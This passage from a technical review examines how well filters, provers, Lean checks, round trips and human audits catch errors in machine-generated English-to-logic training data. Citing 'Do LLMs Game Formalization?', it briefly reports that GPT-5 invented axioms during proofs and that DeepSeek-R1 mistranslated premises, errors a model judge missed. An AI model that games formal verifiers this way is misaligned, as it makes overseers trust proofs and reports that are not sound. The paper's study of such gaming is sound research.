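| | 10,000 ProofFOL examples | 97.8 | 85.4 | 27.6 |

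On ProofWriter, both students outperformed the much larger untrained models. Mistral made no syntax errors in 600 problems after training, compared with 130 before. LLaMA's score of 53.5 with 5,000 examples is probably a misprint. The group also published error counts for every run, and the 71 syntactic and 15 semantic errors listed for this one leave 514 correct answers, or 85.7%. In every other row the counts match the printed accuracy, and 85.66 appears in a neighbouring column of the same table. If the two numbers were swapped, the second 5,000 examples added less than a point. In a separate run with only 1,000 ProofFOL examples, LLaMA scored 24.5, no better than with a few-shot prompt, so nearly all the gain would have come between 1,000 and 5,000 examples.

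Adding data had less favourable results on ProntoQA. Both students improved greatly over their few-shot scores, but when the number of examples doubled, LLaMA fell from 53.2 to 47.8 while Mistral continued to rise. Thatikonda and colleagues attribute LLaMA's decline to overfitting and speculate that the larger model memorised more of its training data. LLaMA's syntactic errors rose from 108 to 139, while its semantic errors hardly changed, from 126 to 122. Overall, it solved 27 fewer of the 500 problems, and only one score is reported per setting, so chance may account for part of the decline.

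On FOLIO, training on ProofFOL made Mistral worse. Its score fell from 36.0 with a few-shot prompt to 26.1, then recovered only to 27.6. Syntactic errors fell from 95 to 48, but semantic errors rose from 35 to 99. Before training, 108 of its translations ran in the prover, and 68% of those gave the right verdict. After training on 10,000 examples, 155 ran but only 36% of those were right, roughly the rate expected from guessing among three labels. Mistral may have learned to translate FOLIO's more complicated English using the simple patterns of ProofWriter, which produces formulas that run but leave out part of the meaning. LLaMA's score, by contrast, rose from 24.1 to 34.5, and it solved only one problem fewer than LLaMA-2 70B.

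The group also trained versions of the students to give the verdict directly, without formulas. Trained this way on 10,000 examples, Mistral scored 69.5 on ProofWriter and 70.4 on ProntoQA, well below its results with the prover. On FOLIO it scored 66.0, more than twice its score with translation. The prover depends on the formulas it gets, and the students could not yet write usable ones for FOLIO's language.

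### Smaller models in 2026

For their January 2026 paper, Thatikonda and colleagues fine-tuned four newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on ProofFOL and FOLIO together. The models were Google's Gemma-3-4B, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Qwen-3-4B. The training loss covered the whole text of each example, so the students learned to predict ProofWriter's English sentences as well as the formulas.

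The group added a fourth test, 500 problems from the hard part of ProverQA. Neither ProntoQA nor ProverQA was in the students' training data. The paper also reports separately two measures that the earlier accuracy scores combined. The execution rate is the share of translations that the prover can run, and accuracy is the share that lead to the right verdict. In the table, the first number in each pair is for the model before fine-tuning, with five worked examples in the prompt, and the second is for the fine-tuned model.

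| Test | Model | Execution rate (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Gemma-3-4B | 74.5 → 98.8 | 58.3 → 96.8 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 87.0 → 100 | 68.7 → 97.8 |
| | Qwen-2.5-3B | 36.7 → 96.8 | 25.5 → 93.3 |
| | Qwen-3-4B | 42.7 → 95.0 | 35.5 → 92.8 |
| FOLIO | Gemma-3-4B | 58.1 → 66.0 | 33.0 → 36.9 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 45.3 → 61.1 | 28.1 → 38.9 |
| | Qwen-2.5-3B | 27.6 → 57.6 | 19.2 → 30.0 |
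| | Qwen-3-4B | 6.4 → 60.1 | 3.4 → 40.4 |
| ProntoQA (unseen) | Gemma-3-4B | 5.6 → 51.8 | 0.8 → 23.2 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 6.4 → 44.6 | 2.6 → 30.6 |
| | Qwen-2.5-3B | 4.4 → 55.6 | 0.4 → 21.6 |
| | Qwen-3-4B | 2.8 → 62.2 | 1.2 → 51.6 |
| ProverQA (unseen) | Gemma-3-4B | 28.4 → 65.8 | 9.4 → 33.6 |
| | Phi-4-mini | 48.4 → 42.2 | 18.2 → 24.4 |
| | Qwen-2.5-3B | 7.6 → 50.4 | 3.0 → 22.2 |
| | Qwen-3-4B | 0.0 → 64.8 | 0.0 → 40.8 |

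Accuracy rose in all sixteen comparisons, partly because the models followed the format so badly before training. On ProverQA, Qwen-3-4B produced nothing the prover could run, so its starting score of zero is little evidence of how well it handles logic.

On FOLIO, most of the improvement came from more translations being well-formed enough to run. Among Gemma's translations that ran, 57% gave the right verdict before training and 56% after. Phi's share rose from 62% to 64%, and Qwen-2.5's fell from 70% to 52%. On the two unseen datasets, the translations that ran also became more accurate, which is better evidence that the students had learned something about translation itself. But all four students scored well below the 85.4 that Mistral 7B achieved on ProntoQA in 2024. The reason is unclear, because the new students are smaller and the set-up differs in several details.

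Execution rate dropped only for Phi-4-mini on ProverQA. Thatikonda and colleagues attribute the drop to the large number of premises per problem, which made the model lose track of the required format. Small models also got stuck repeating the same predicate until they reached the length limit. The group's remedy, incremental inference, splits the work into two calls. The student writes only the predicates in the first call, then receives that list and writes the formulas in the second. With this method, Phi's execution rate on ProverQA rose to 53.4% and its accuracy to 31.0%. Qwen-3-4B gained even more on ProntoQA, where its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 64.4%. But Qwen-2.5-3B lost about two points on each of the unseen datasets.

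To see whether the students stick to their own vocabulary, the group compared the set L of predicates in the list with the set F of predicates in the formulas:

coverage = |L ∩ F| / |F|

usage = |L ∩ F| / |L|

Suppose a student lists the predicates Rabbit and Fur, then writes formulas with Rabbit, Fur and HasFur. Usage is 100% because it used every predicate on the list, and coverage is 67% because only two of the three predicates in the formulas were listed. Incremental inference raised Phi's coverage on ProverQA from 46% to 62%. On ProofWriter, the source of most of the training data, Phi scored 100% on both measures with either method. As the group acknowledges, high coverage does not guarantee a correct translation, since a consistent set of predicates can still miss part of what a sentence means.

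Arity errors were harder to remove than formatting errors. Fine-tuning reduced Gemma's arity errors on ProntoQA only from 187 to 106, and the researchers suspect that the dataset's invented words confuse the models when they choose predicates. Counts of one type of error can mislead, though, because outputs that fail on format never reach the arity check. Qwen-3-4B's arity errors on ProntoQA rose from 3 to 32 with training, but before training 483 of its 500 outputs had failed on format.

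### The human-written share of the training data

The training data for all the fine-tuned students in the table of 2024 results, and for all four from 2026, included FOLIO's human-written translations to guard against spurious patterns in GPT-4o's output. In the 2026 paper, the group writes that mixed data is "particularly conducive to generalization". However, neither paper isolates the effect of including FOLIO, because the group never trained a student on 5,000 or 10,000 ProofFOL examples without FOLIO and tested it on the same datasets.

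Comparing the runs with 5,000 and 10,000 ProofFOL examples cannot answer the question either. If both runs included all of FOLIO's roughly 1,000 training examples, FOLIO's share of the training data fell from about 17% to 9% as the amount of ProofFOL doubled. LLaMA's decline on ProntoQA could then be due to the additional silver data, the smaller share of FOLIO examples, or neither.

The 2024 paper does include something close to the opposite test, which measures what ProofFOL adds to FOLIO. Trained on FOLIO alone, LLaMA-2 13B scored 22.7 on FOLIO's human-written test problems, slightly below its few-shot score. Adding 5,000 ProofFOL examples to the training data raised the score to 26.1, and adding 10,000 instead raised it to 34.5.

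Thatikonda and colleagues got a larger gain from the human-written data by using it more thoroughly. They split each FOLIO example into smaller tasks, first the predicates and then one formula at a time, which turned about 1,000 examples into about 7,000. LLaMA's score rose to 32.0. They then trained two small correction models based on Google's T5-Large, one for lists of predicates and one for formulas. Much of the training data was lists and formulas the group had deliberately damaged, for instance by leaving out a predicate or moving a quantifier. When the predicate model corrected during generation and the formula model corrected afterwards, the score reached 37.4, higher than with 10,000 ProofFOL examples. When the formula model also corrected during generation, the score fell to 29.6, because a bad correction led the student to make errors in the formulas that followed.

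The human-written data has its own errors. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, reviewed the 275 entries of FOLIO's validation set by hand and found incorrect formulas in 117 of them (42.5%), of which 29 had syntactic errors and 88 had semantic ones. Another 12 entries had correct formulas but ambiguous English that allowed more than one defensible translation. The team also ran the original formulas through Z3, an automated solver, and its result differed from the stored label 18% of the time. A filter like ProofFOL's would have removed those problems. They warn that the training set may contain similar errors. If it does, mixing in FOLIO protected the students from GPT-4o's habits but also exposed them to some mistakes by human annotators.

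GPT-4's translations did no better in the same audit. Brunello and colleagues also checked 100 test examples from MALLS, a dataset of single sentences that GPT-4 wrote and translated. They found incorrect formulas in 42 of them, although the dataset's creators had said that humans had checked the test set. ProofFOL's much lower error count is probably due as much to ProofWriter's simple sentences as to the filter.

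The students' FOLIO scores also come from the validation set, where Brunello and colleagues put the share of wrong labels at 8.4%. A student can lose points for a correct translation when the label is wrong, but an 8.4% error rate cannot explain scores between 26% and 40%. Stronger models do much better on the same material without special training. Given the predicates, Google's Gemma 4 31B translated 74.2% of the FOLIO test items correctly when judged against the revised formulas, and 50.9% when judged against the original ones.

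## Estimating the errors that pass the filter

ProofFOL's filter checks about 20 translated statements by a single verdict, so it can miss many mistakes. A wrong translation can produce the right verdict in at least four ways, and each requires a different extra check.

### Wrong formulas with the right verdict

Take "All rabbits have fur" and "Bo is a rabbit" again, with "Bo has fur" as the conclusion. Suppose the teacher writes:

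```
∀x (Rabbit(x) ∧ Fur(x))
Rabbit(bo)
Fur(bo)
```

The first line now means that everything is a rabbit and has fur. The prover substitutes bo for x, derives Fur(bo) and returns True, which matches the label.

This formula is too strong. It entails the correct one, so anything that follows from the correct premises also follows from the faulty ones. As long as the premises don't contradict one another, the prover therefore still returns the right answer for problems labelled True or False, and the filter can catch the mistake only when the label is Unknown. For example, if the passage leaves open whether Tom is a rabbit, the faulty formula still implies that he is, and the filter removes the problem because the prover's answer doesn't match the label. A direct check is to invent a name that appears nowhere in the passage, such as c, and test whether the prover can derive Rabbit(c). It shouldn't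 be able to, because the passage gives no information about c. A simpler program can flag every ∀ that applies directly to an ∧, which is rarely what an English sentence means.

Translations that are too weak, by contrast, prove nothing that the correct premises don't prove, so every problem labelled Unknown still comes out as Unknown. The earlier mistranslation ∃x (Rabbit(x) → Fur(x)) fails when the conclusion is "Bo has fur" but passes when it is "Bo is white". The same happens with a translation that uses Fur in one line and HasFur in another. The remedy is to test the same translated premises on a statement labelled True or False. FOLIO's validation set has nearly three conclusions per passage (202 for 73 passages). A pipeline for such data can require one translation of a passage's premises to give the right verdict on all of that passage's conclusions.

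Contradictory premises are more dangerous because they entail every statement. If the passage also says that Tom is not a rabbit, the formula that makes everything a rabbit contradicts it. The prover can then prove both "Bo is white" and "Bo is not white". A program that tests the statement before its negation returns True for any conclusion, so every such problem labelled True passes the filter.

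Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, measured how often this happens in a system that rechecks a language model's "Uncertain" answers. Prover9 tries to prove the statement, then its negation, and the system changes the answer if either attempt succeeds. Of 52 wrong changes, 41 relied on contradictory premises, as did 28 correct changes, which were right only because the label happened to be True. A solver can catch these cases by checking whether all the premises can be true together before testing the conclusion. When the system refused to use contradictory premises, 96.4% of its changes on ProverQA were correct, but accuracy fell by 1.5 points. A builder of training data should accept that loss, since a verdict from contradictory formulas is a false accept even when it happens to match the label.

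A mistranslated premise also passes if the proof never uses it. Suppose the passage includes "All tortoises are slow" and the teacher reverses it, writing ∀x (Slow(x) → Tortoise(x)). The proof about Bo doesn't use this premise, so the verdict stays the same. Provers can list the premises a proof used, and a program can mark the others as untested. Developers can then test them with other conclusions or leave them out of the training example. This doesn't work for Unknown verdicts, because there is no proof to inspect.

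A related check for mathematics uses Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. If a problem has one right answer but Lean accepts proofs for two different answers, the formal version of the problem must be wrong. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) uses this test, which flagged 1.8% of the problems that GPT-5.6 Sol had formalised. Among flagged statements written by weaker models, two model judges both rated 83.1% unfaithful and 7.6% faithful. When told that Lean had accepted two answers, the judges changed their verdicts on that 7.6%.

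None of these checks can detect a predicate with the wrong meaning if the teacher uses it consistently. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-R1 used the predicate Adores to translate a phrase about a design by Max. A prover doesn't use the meanings of predicate names, so a consistent swap of this kind leaves every verdict unchanged.

### The share of wrong examples among those kept

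Three quantities determine how many wrong examples survive. Let a be the teacher's accuracy, e the chance that a wrong output passes and r the chance that the filter rejects a right one. The filter keeps a fraction (1 − a)e of all outputs that are wrong and a fraction a(1 − r) that are right, so

share wrong among those kept = (1 − a)e / [(1 − a)e + a(1 − r)]

Suppose a = 0.65 and r = 0, and a wrong translation yields one of three equally common labels at random, so e = 1/3. Out of 1,000 outputs, all 650 correct ones pass, along with about 117 of the 350 wrong ones. The wrong ones make up 15% of the 767 that pass. If extra checks reduce e to 0.05, about 18 wrong outputs pass and their share falls below 3%. The retention rate also falls, from 77% to 67%, so a high retention rate can be a sign of a weak filter.

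The errors can also be concentrated in one label, which the average doesn't show. If every faulty translation returned Unknown, and a third of the labels were Unknown, e would again be 1/3 and the overall share 15%. But all the false accepts would be labelled Unknown, and 35% of the kept examples with that label would be wrong. Estimating the share separately for each label is safer.

Setting r = 0 assumes that the filter rejects no good examples, which is optimistic. About 8% of FOLIO's validation conclusions have wrong labels, and a correct translation of one of those fails the comparison. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* examined 124 cases in which a model's proof passed the formal check but reached the wrong definite answer. A model judge found the formalisation faithful in 95 of them (77%), and a label filter would have rejected all 95. Rejecting good examples also raises the share of bad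 ones among those that pass, from 15% to 18% with r = 0.2 in the first calculation.

Developers can estimate all three quantities by checking one random sample of kept outputs and another of rejected ones. Suppose a filter keeps 700 of 1,000 outputs, and reviewers find that 3% of the kept ones are wrong and 10% of the rejected ones are right. Then 21 wrong outputs passed and 270 did not, so e is about 7%. The filter rejected 30 right outputs and kept 679, so r is about 4% and a about 71%. Developers can estimate e with less work by damaging correct formulas on purpose, as Thatikonda and colleagues did to train their correction models, and counting how many still pass. However, a teacher's real mistakes may be subtler than artificial ones.

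The error rate also depends on whether it is counted per statement or per problem. The hand check of ProofFOL found 11 errors of meaning in 1,018 statements, or about 1%. If those errors fall at random, a problem with 20 statements has about a one in five chance of containing at least one. If they cluster, the share of faulty problems is lower, but it could still be many times the error rate per statement.

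### False accepts on hard problems

The formula treats a as one number for the whole dataset, although a teacher's accuracy varies from problem to problem. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same formula with r = 0 to study what happens when a model keeps trying until an answer passes. If the first passing answer comes on attempt N, they estimate the problem's pass rate at 1/N. A low pass rate suggests low accuracy, which makes the passing answer more likely to be wrong. They prove that this risk rises with every additional attempt. With e = 0.05, it is about 5% when the first passing answer comes on the second attempt, 37% on the eighth and 79% on the sixteenth.

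Rao and colleagues tested the prediction on mathematics problems, which they grouped by the number of attempts required. They had human experts and two model judges re-mark a sample of the accepted answers.

| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% wrong | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

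All three evaluators found more false accepts on harder problems, but the model judges found only about a quarter to a half as many as the experts. Relying on either judge would have made the data look much cleaner than it was.

Repeated attempts also make label errors more harmful. When Rao and colleagues replaced 20% of the correct answers with "0", a model produced a matching answer in 4.3% of cases with two attempts per problem and in 28.1% with sixteen.

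The danger is greater in the translation task, which has only three possible labels. Suppose the teacher cannot translate a passage correctly, and each wrong translation independently has a one-in-three chance of matching the label. After four attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%. Real mistakes tend to repeat, which lowers this figure, but resampling until something passes will still leave many false accepts among the hard examples. Storing the number of attempts with each example lets reviewers concentrate on those that took many.

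The Lean study found the same tendency, though resampling was not the cause. Among the formal statements that passed, unfaithful ones were most common for AIME, the hardest of the three problem sets, less common for AMC, and least common for MATH-500, the easiest.

### What reviewers found in FOLIO and MALLS

The MALLS dataset shows how many errors survive when a filter checks little beyond form. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models*, prompted GPT-4 to write single sentences with their formulas, and had collected 34,000 pairs by May 2023. To keep the sentences varied, their program told GPT-4 to avoid words and phrases that had become too common. A parser removed ungrammatical formulas, and a second program rejected a formula if too few of its terms appeared in the sentence. The team could not compare verdicts because the pairs had no labels.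 They recommended using MALLS for training and human-checked data for evaluation.

One of the sentences is "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities." The formula in MALLS is

∀x (Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)))

which reverses the condition. It says that every relaxing vacation has scenery and activities, not that scenery and activities make a vacation relaxing. The grammar is fine and every term comes from the sentence, so both programs accept it.

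In a June 2026 audit, Brunello and colleagues found 42 wrong formulas among 100 MALLS items. Only 3 of the 42 broke the rules of grammar. The audit used the first 100 items of the test set rather than a random sample. If those items are typical, the 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong formulas in the whole test set is about 33% to 52%.

The 42.5% error rate for FOLIO's human-written formulas is the share of entries that are wrong. An entry can be a whole passage of about six sentences, and a single bad formula makes it wrong. If each faulty entry contains just one bad sentence, about 82% of the sentences are right, which agrees with earlier measurements on single FOLIO sentences.

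Two reviewers trained in logic each reviewed half of the entries and then checked the other's half. For 9.1% of the FOLIO entries and 7% of the MALLS entries, they disagreed on whether the original formula was correct, and they settled these cases by discussion. They also marked 17.8% of the FOLIO entries and 51% of the MALLS entries as ambiguous. For example, "some pets" can mean at least one pet or at least two. As a control, they also reviewed 213 logic-course formulas that instructors had already validated, and found no errors.

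The team then gave three models the predicates for each entry and used Z3 to test whether the models' formulas were equivalent to the reference.

| Model | FOLIO: original → corrected | MALLS: original → corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.9 → 74.2 | 66.0 → 86.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.5 → 58.5 | 52.1 → 68.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.4 → 61.5 | 49.0 → 68.0 |

Gemma led GPT-4o-mini on FOLIO by 2.5 points with the original references and by 12.7 points with the corrected ones. Part of the gain may come from better predicates, because the models also received corrected predicate lists.

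Full review is slow, so Brunello and colleagues tested a way to send reviewers to the suspicious items first. A model reads each sentence and its formula and answers "yes" (correct), "no" (wrong) or "?" (ambiguous or uncertain). If the answer is "no" or "?", it also proposes a replacement. Reviewers begin with any malformed outputs, then take the "?" items, the "no" items and finally the "yes" items. In a simulation with a reviewer who never makes mistakes, using Gemma's verdicts to order the review brought FOLIO to 90% accuracy after about 20% of its entries and MALLS after about 5%. In random order, reaching 90% would have meant reviewing 76% of the entries in either dataset.

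Better ordering alone can't produce these savings. MALLS started at 58% correct, so fixing 5 items in 100 could raise it to 63% at most. Most of the improvement must come from Gemma's replacements, which the method accepts unless a person changes them, so the choice of model matters a great deal. The best GPT-4o-mini configurations needed 40% or more of FOLIO to reach the same accuracy. Prompts that told Gemma to assume the formula was wrong, or to answer "?" at the slightest doubt, gave worse results than neutral prompts.

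Gemma output "yes" for about half of the items, and more than 97% of those were correct. Developers could train on that half without further review, but they might lose many of the hardest examples.

### Right answers with wrong steps

When the teacher writes a reasoning trace, checking only the final answer leaves even more text unexamined. Jiang, Peng and colleagues examined traces from medical exam questions in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (May 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on solutions by DeepSeek-V3.2 and compared the student with the original model on 1,273 test questions. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, judged each reasoning step separately, given the question and the correct answer. Its instructions were to ignore style and look only for factual errors.

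During training, the student's accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3% with a single answer per question, and from 74.7% to 84.4% with a vote among 64 answers. The share of its steps that contained errors also rose, from 30.6% to 50.3%. The teacher's share was 17.3%, so the student did not simply copy the teacher's mistakes.

Filtering by answer would not have removed the problem. On the 784 questions that both the original model and the student answered correctly, the share of judged steps that were wrong still rose from 22.1% for the original model to 37.5% for the student. A developer who trained another model on only the student's correct answers would pass on these errors.

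The voting results help explain how answers can improve while the reasoning gets worse. After training, the vote was right on 159 questions it had previously got wrong. On 123 of these, the right option had already been the original model's second choice, so a small shift in probability was enough to change the answer. The student had also learned to write fluent explanations in the teacher's style, but it lacked the knowledge to get each detail right.

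The size of the increase depends on the judge. It was 19.8 points with Kimi-K2.6 and between 7.7 and 14.3 points with other judge set-ups. There was still an increase when the judge was not given the correct answer. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them put the error rates at 27.4% for the original model, 40.7% for the student and 2.4% for the teacher.

This does not happen in every case of distillation. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations, the error rate fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%. Mistral-7B, a weaker student, improved on the medical questions in both respects, with its step errors falling from 56.5% to 49.1%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest when a short answer gives little information about a long explanation and the student is good enough to imitate an expert's style. Translation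 into logic meets the first condition, since a three-way verdict gives little information about 20 formulas, but nobody has yet run the same audit on it.

Logic does allow a finer check. In *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, Ansari and Liza (2026) tested 386 step-by-step derivations that people had written for FOLIO problems. They had a model translate each step into formal logic and used Z3 to check whether it followed from its cited premises. Only 202 derivations (52.3%) met all the criteria. Of 230 steps that failed, 191 followed from the full set of premises, so most of the failures were missing citations. The other 39 failures were caused by human reasoning errors (21), translation errors (11) and dataset errors (7). Canoğlu and Qara apply the same kind of test to a model's proof and discard the steps that fail.

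### How many examples to check by hand

Automatic checks can lower the error rate, but measuring what remains takes people and a random sample. Suppose a fraction p of the kept examples is wrong. The chance of finding no errors in n random examples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For n = 300 the result is 0.99%. A reviewer who finds no errors in 300 random examples can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the reviewer finds errors, the limit rises, as the table shows.

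| Examples checked | No errors | 1 error | 3 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

A small audit gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Ansari and Liza checked 50 random steps that had passed Z3 and found that 46 (92%) were faithful translations. Their 95% confidence interval is 81.2% to 96.8%, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%.

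These limits hold only if the reviewer notices every error. The two experts in the FOLIO audit initially disagreed on about one entry in eleven, so a single reader is likely to miss some errors. If a reviewer catches only 80% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.2% instead of 1%.

The limits also apply only to the population that the sample came from. A clean sample of 300 from the whole dataset may include just a handful of problems that took eight attempts, which is too few to estimate their error rate well. To bound the rate at 1% among those problems, or among the ones labelled Unknown, reviewers need 300 examples from that group. Items that a model has flagged as suspicious are useful for repairs but not for the estimate, because their error rate is higher than the whole dataset's.

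## Checking data that has no known answers

ProofFOL's filter depends on the trusted verdicts that ProofWriter supplies with its problems. Most English text has no such verdict, and neither do questions that a model invents, so developers need a substitute.

### Translating solutions into Lean

Leang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Theorem Prover as a Judge for Synthetic Data Generation*, used Lean to check mathematics problems that a model had invented. The model wrote questions to fit example solutions, and two versions of GPT-4o solved each question. The checks then ran in four steps:

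1. GPT-4o restates the question in symbols and translates it into Lean.
2. GPT-4o translates the Lean version back into English and compares it with the original. If the two don't match, the question is dropped.
3. GPT-4o translates each step of the solution into Lean.
4. Lean verifies the solution if every step holds and marks it false if it refutes any step. If the code doesn't run, GPT-4o receives the error message and tries again, up to five times.

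The retries raised the share of translations that Lean could run from 60% to 87%, though a translation that runs may still be inaccurate. In a sample of 356 solutions, about 40% needed at least one retry. Most successful retries came by the third attempt, and solutions that needed more than three attempts often failed even after seven.

The group labelled 54 of the checked solutions by hand. Lean's result agreed with the hand label in 46 cases, while OpenAI's o1-mini, judging without Lean, agreed in 35. The printed table seems to have its axes swapped, because the totals for the two methods match only if the columns hold the hand labels. On that reading, 17 of the 54 solutions were wrong, and Lean accepted 3 of them while o1-mini accepted 7. Lean therefore accepted about 18% of the wrong solutions, but with so few of them the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 43%.

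If Lean verified both solutions to a question, the group used them for supervised fine-tuning. If it verified one and refuted the other, the group used the pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two answers. The whole dataset had only 3,508 examples. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 82.4% before this training. It scored 81.6% after fine-tuning on verified solutions alone and 82.2% after fine-tuning on all solutions. Adding DPO after fine-tuning on verified solutions raised the score to 83.8%. Discarding the solutions Lean rejected therefore didn't help, in line with the OpenThoughts results on answer filters, but using them as bad examples in DPO did.

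### When the translation is wrong

Lean checks only the statement it receives. If GPT-4o leaves out a condition, or replaces a doubtful step with an easier one, Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A strong prover can also bypass a mistake. If a solution derives a false statement b from a, and then c from b, the prover may prove c from a without using b.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSieve*, measured how much these problems matter. Their system looks for the first error in a written proof. It splits the proof into small steps, translates the suspicious ones into Lean and scores each translation:

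score = √(P × C) × H

P measures how well the translation preserves the premises, C measures how well it preserves the conclusion, and H is an overall rating that covers faults such as a reversed implication. All three range from 0 to 1. A translation that preserves the conclusion perfectly but only half of the premises scores at most 0.71. The system revises low-scoring translations and ignores Lean's result for any that still score too low.

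| Method | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the whole proof | 72.3 | 53.7 |
| Model reviews small steps, without Lean | 73.4 | 71.1 |
| Lean added, translation check relaxed | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Lean added, full translation check | 81.4 | 74.0 |

The table gives the percentage of 350 olympiad-style proofs for which the system found the first error, or correctly reported that there was none. Lean's evidence helped only with the full translation check. With the check relaxed, GPT-5.4 did worse than without Lean. But a model does the translation check, so this method still depends on a model reading the English correctly.

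That judgement can fail. In one experiment in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, models translated the premises and then wrote the proofs. GPT-5 invented axioms during the proof, which comparing the two stages could expose. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first stage, and a model judge missed the errors.

In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) test a translation into logic by checking what it implies and what implies it. For example, a correct translation of "All rabbits have fur" should imply "If Bo is a rabbit, Bo has fur", and "Everything has fur" should imply the translation. The faulty formula ∀x (Rabbit(x) ∧ Fur(x)) passes the first test but fails the second, because it is false if everything has fur but some things aren't rabbits. A model writes these test statements, called probes, and Lean tries to prove the implications.

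The pair tested this on a benchmark of 2,183 English statements with Lean versions, some of which contained errors of known types. Lean's check that a statement is well formed caught 41% of the faulty versions, and a model judge caught 63%. The probes caught 90%, but they also flagged 3% of the correct versions. A model also has to translate the probes into Lean, so a misreading that affects both the probes and the original translation can still pass.

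### Round trips

In a round-trip check, a model turns a sentence into a formula, the formula back into English and the new English into a second formula. A solver then tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) applied this check to 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. Between 45% and 67% of the rules passed at first with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. The model then identified the step that had failed and redid it, up to three times, which raised the pass rates to between 79% and 86%. When Claude diagnosed GPT's failures instead, GPT's pass rates reached 91% on traffic rules and 95% on wildlife rules.

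One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed the round-trip test. Thirteen of the 14 that had passed were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had only minor faults. A filter based on this test would have discarded eight faithful formulas along with three slightly flawed ones. A failed round trip is therefore weak evidence against a formula, since the error may have arisen in the translation back.

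A more serious weakness is that the check doesn't use the original sentence after the first step. If the teacher translates "All rabbits have fur" as ∀x (Rabbit(x) ∧ Fur(x)), a competent model turns the formula into "Everything is a rabbit and has fur". That sentence translates back into the same formula, so the faulty translation passes.

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) measured how often this happens with Qwen2.5-7B. They took correct translations of ProofWriter sentences and changed one detail in each, such as a quantifier or the direction of an implication. The round trip accepted 78% of the damaged formulas and 90% of the correct ones. Comparing the returned English with the original sentence would address this weakness, but it usually requires another model's judgement.

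### Surrogate tasks

A surrogate task tests a piece of text by using it for something with a checkable result. Singh, Kanade and colleagues (2024), in *An empirical study of validating synthetic data for formula generation*, collected 7,833 spreadsheet formulas with their tables from public workbooks and had GPT-4 describe each formula in English. The formulas were real, so only the descriptions needed checking. GPT-4 checked them in three ways:

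- **Output prediction:** GPT-4 reads the description and the table and works out the values of the new column. A program compares them with the formula's results.
- **Python:** GPT-4 writes a Python program from the description, and the program's output must match the formula's.
- **Classification:** GPT-4 reads the description and the formula and answers whether they match.

Suppose a formula takes 10% off prices above 100, and GPT-4 describes it as "take 10% off the price". The Python program gives a different result from the formula for any price of 100 or less. If every price in the table is above 100, though, the outputs match and the faulty description passes. A correct description can also fail, because GPT-4 can make mistakes in carrying it out. This affected output prediction most, since GPT-4 had to do the arithmetic itself. The descriptions that passed output prediction covered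 only 71 of the 122 spreadsheet functions in the full set, compared with 95 for Python and 109 for classification.

Singh and colleagues judged the checks by fine-tuning four models on each set and testing the models on 139 formula tasks from the programming site Stack Overflow. The scores estimate the percentage of tasks for which at least one of five attempts was right.

| Training data | Examples | Phi-2 | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
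|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 4 | 30 | 36 |
| All descriptions | 7,833 | 8 | 16 | 29 | 32 |
| Passed output prediction | 2,266 | 6 | 17 | 28 | 35 |
| Passed Python | 4,095 | 10 | 14 | 30 | 41 |
| Passed classification | 5,246 | 9 | 14 | 30 | 40 |
| Passed all three | 1,607 | 6 | 13 | 27 | 34 |

The Python check gave the best average while using about half the data. But one point equals only 1.4 tasks, so most of the differences are small. The largest is GPT-4's rise from 32 to 41, or about 12 tasks. Its score without fine-tuning was already 36. Requiring all three checks was not the best choice for any model.

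A second comparison is more convincing. For each check, the group trained the models on 2,266 accepted examples and, separately, on all the rejected ones, which always outnumbered them. Training on the accepted examples gave the better score in 11 of 12 cases and a tie in the other. This suggests that the checks separated better descriptions from worse ones, but it doesn't show how many faulty descriptions passed. GPT-4 both wrote and checked the descriptions, so its checks could repeat the misreadings in its descriptions.

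### Comparing meanings with a grammar

Clark and Katz avoid this problem by deriving formulas from the sentence without a language model. Their program, FOL-Proof, uses the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. The grammar analyses the sentence and keeps its ambiguities open. For "Every rabbit chases a tortoise", the program derives two formulas:

```
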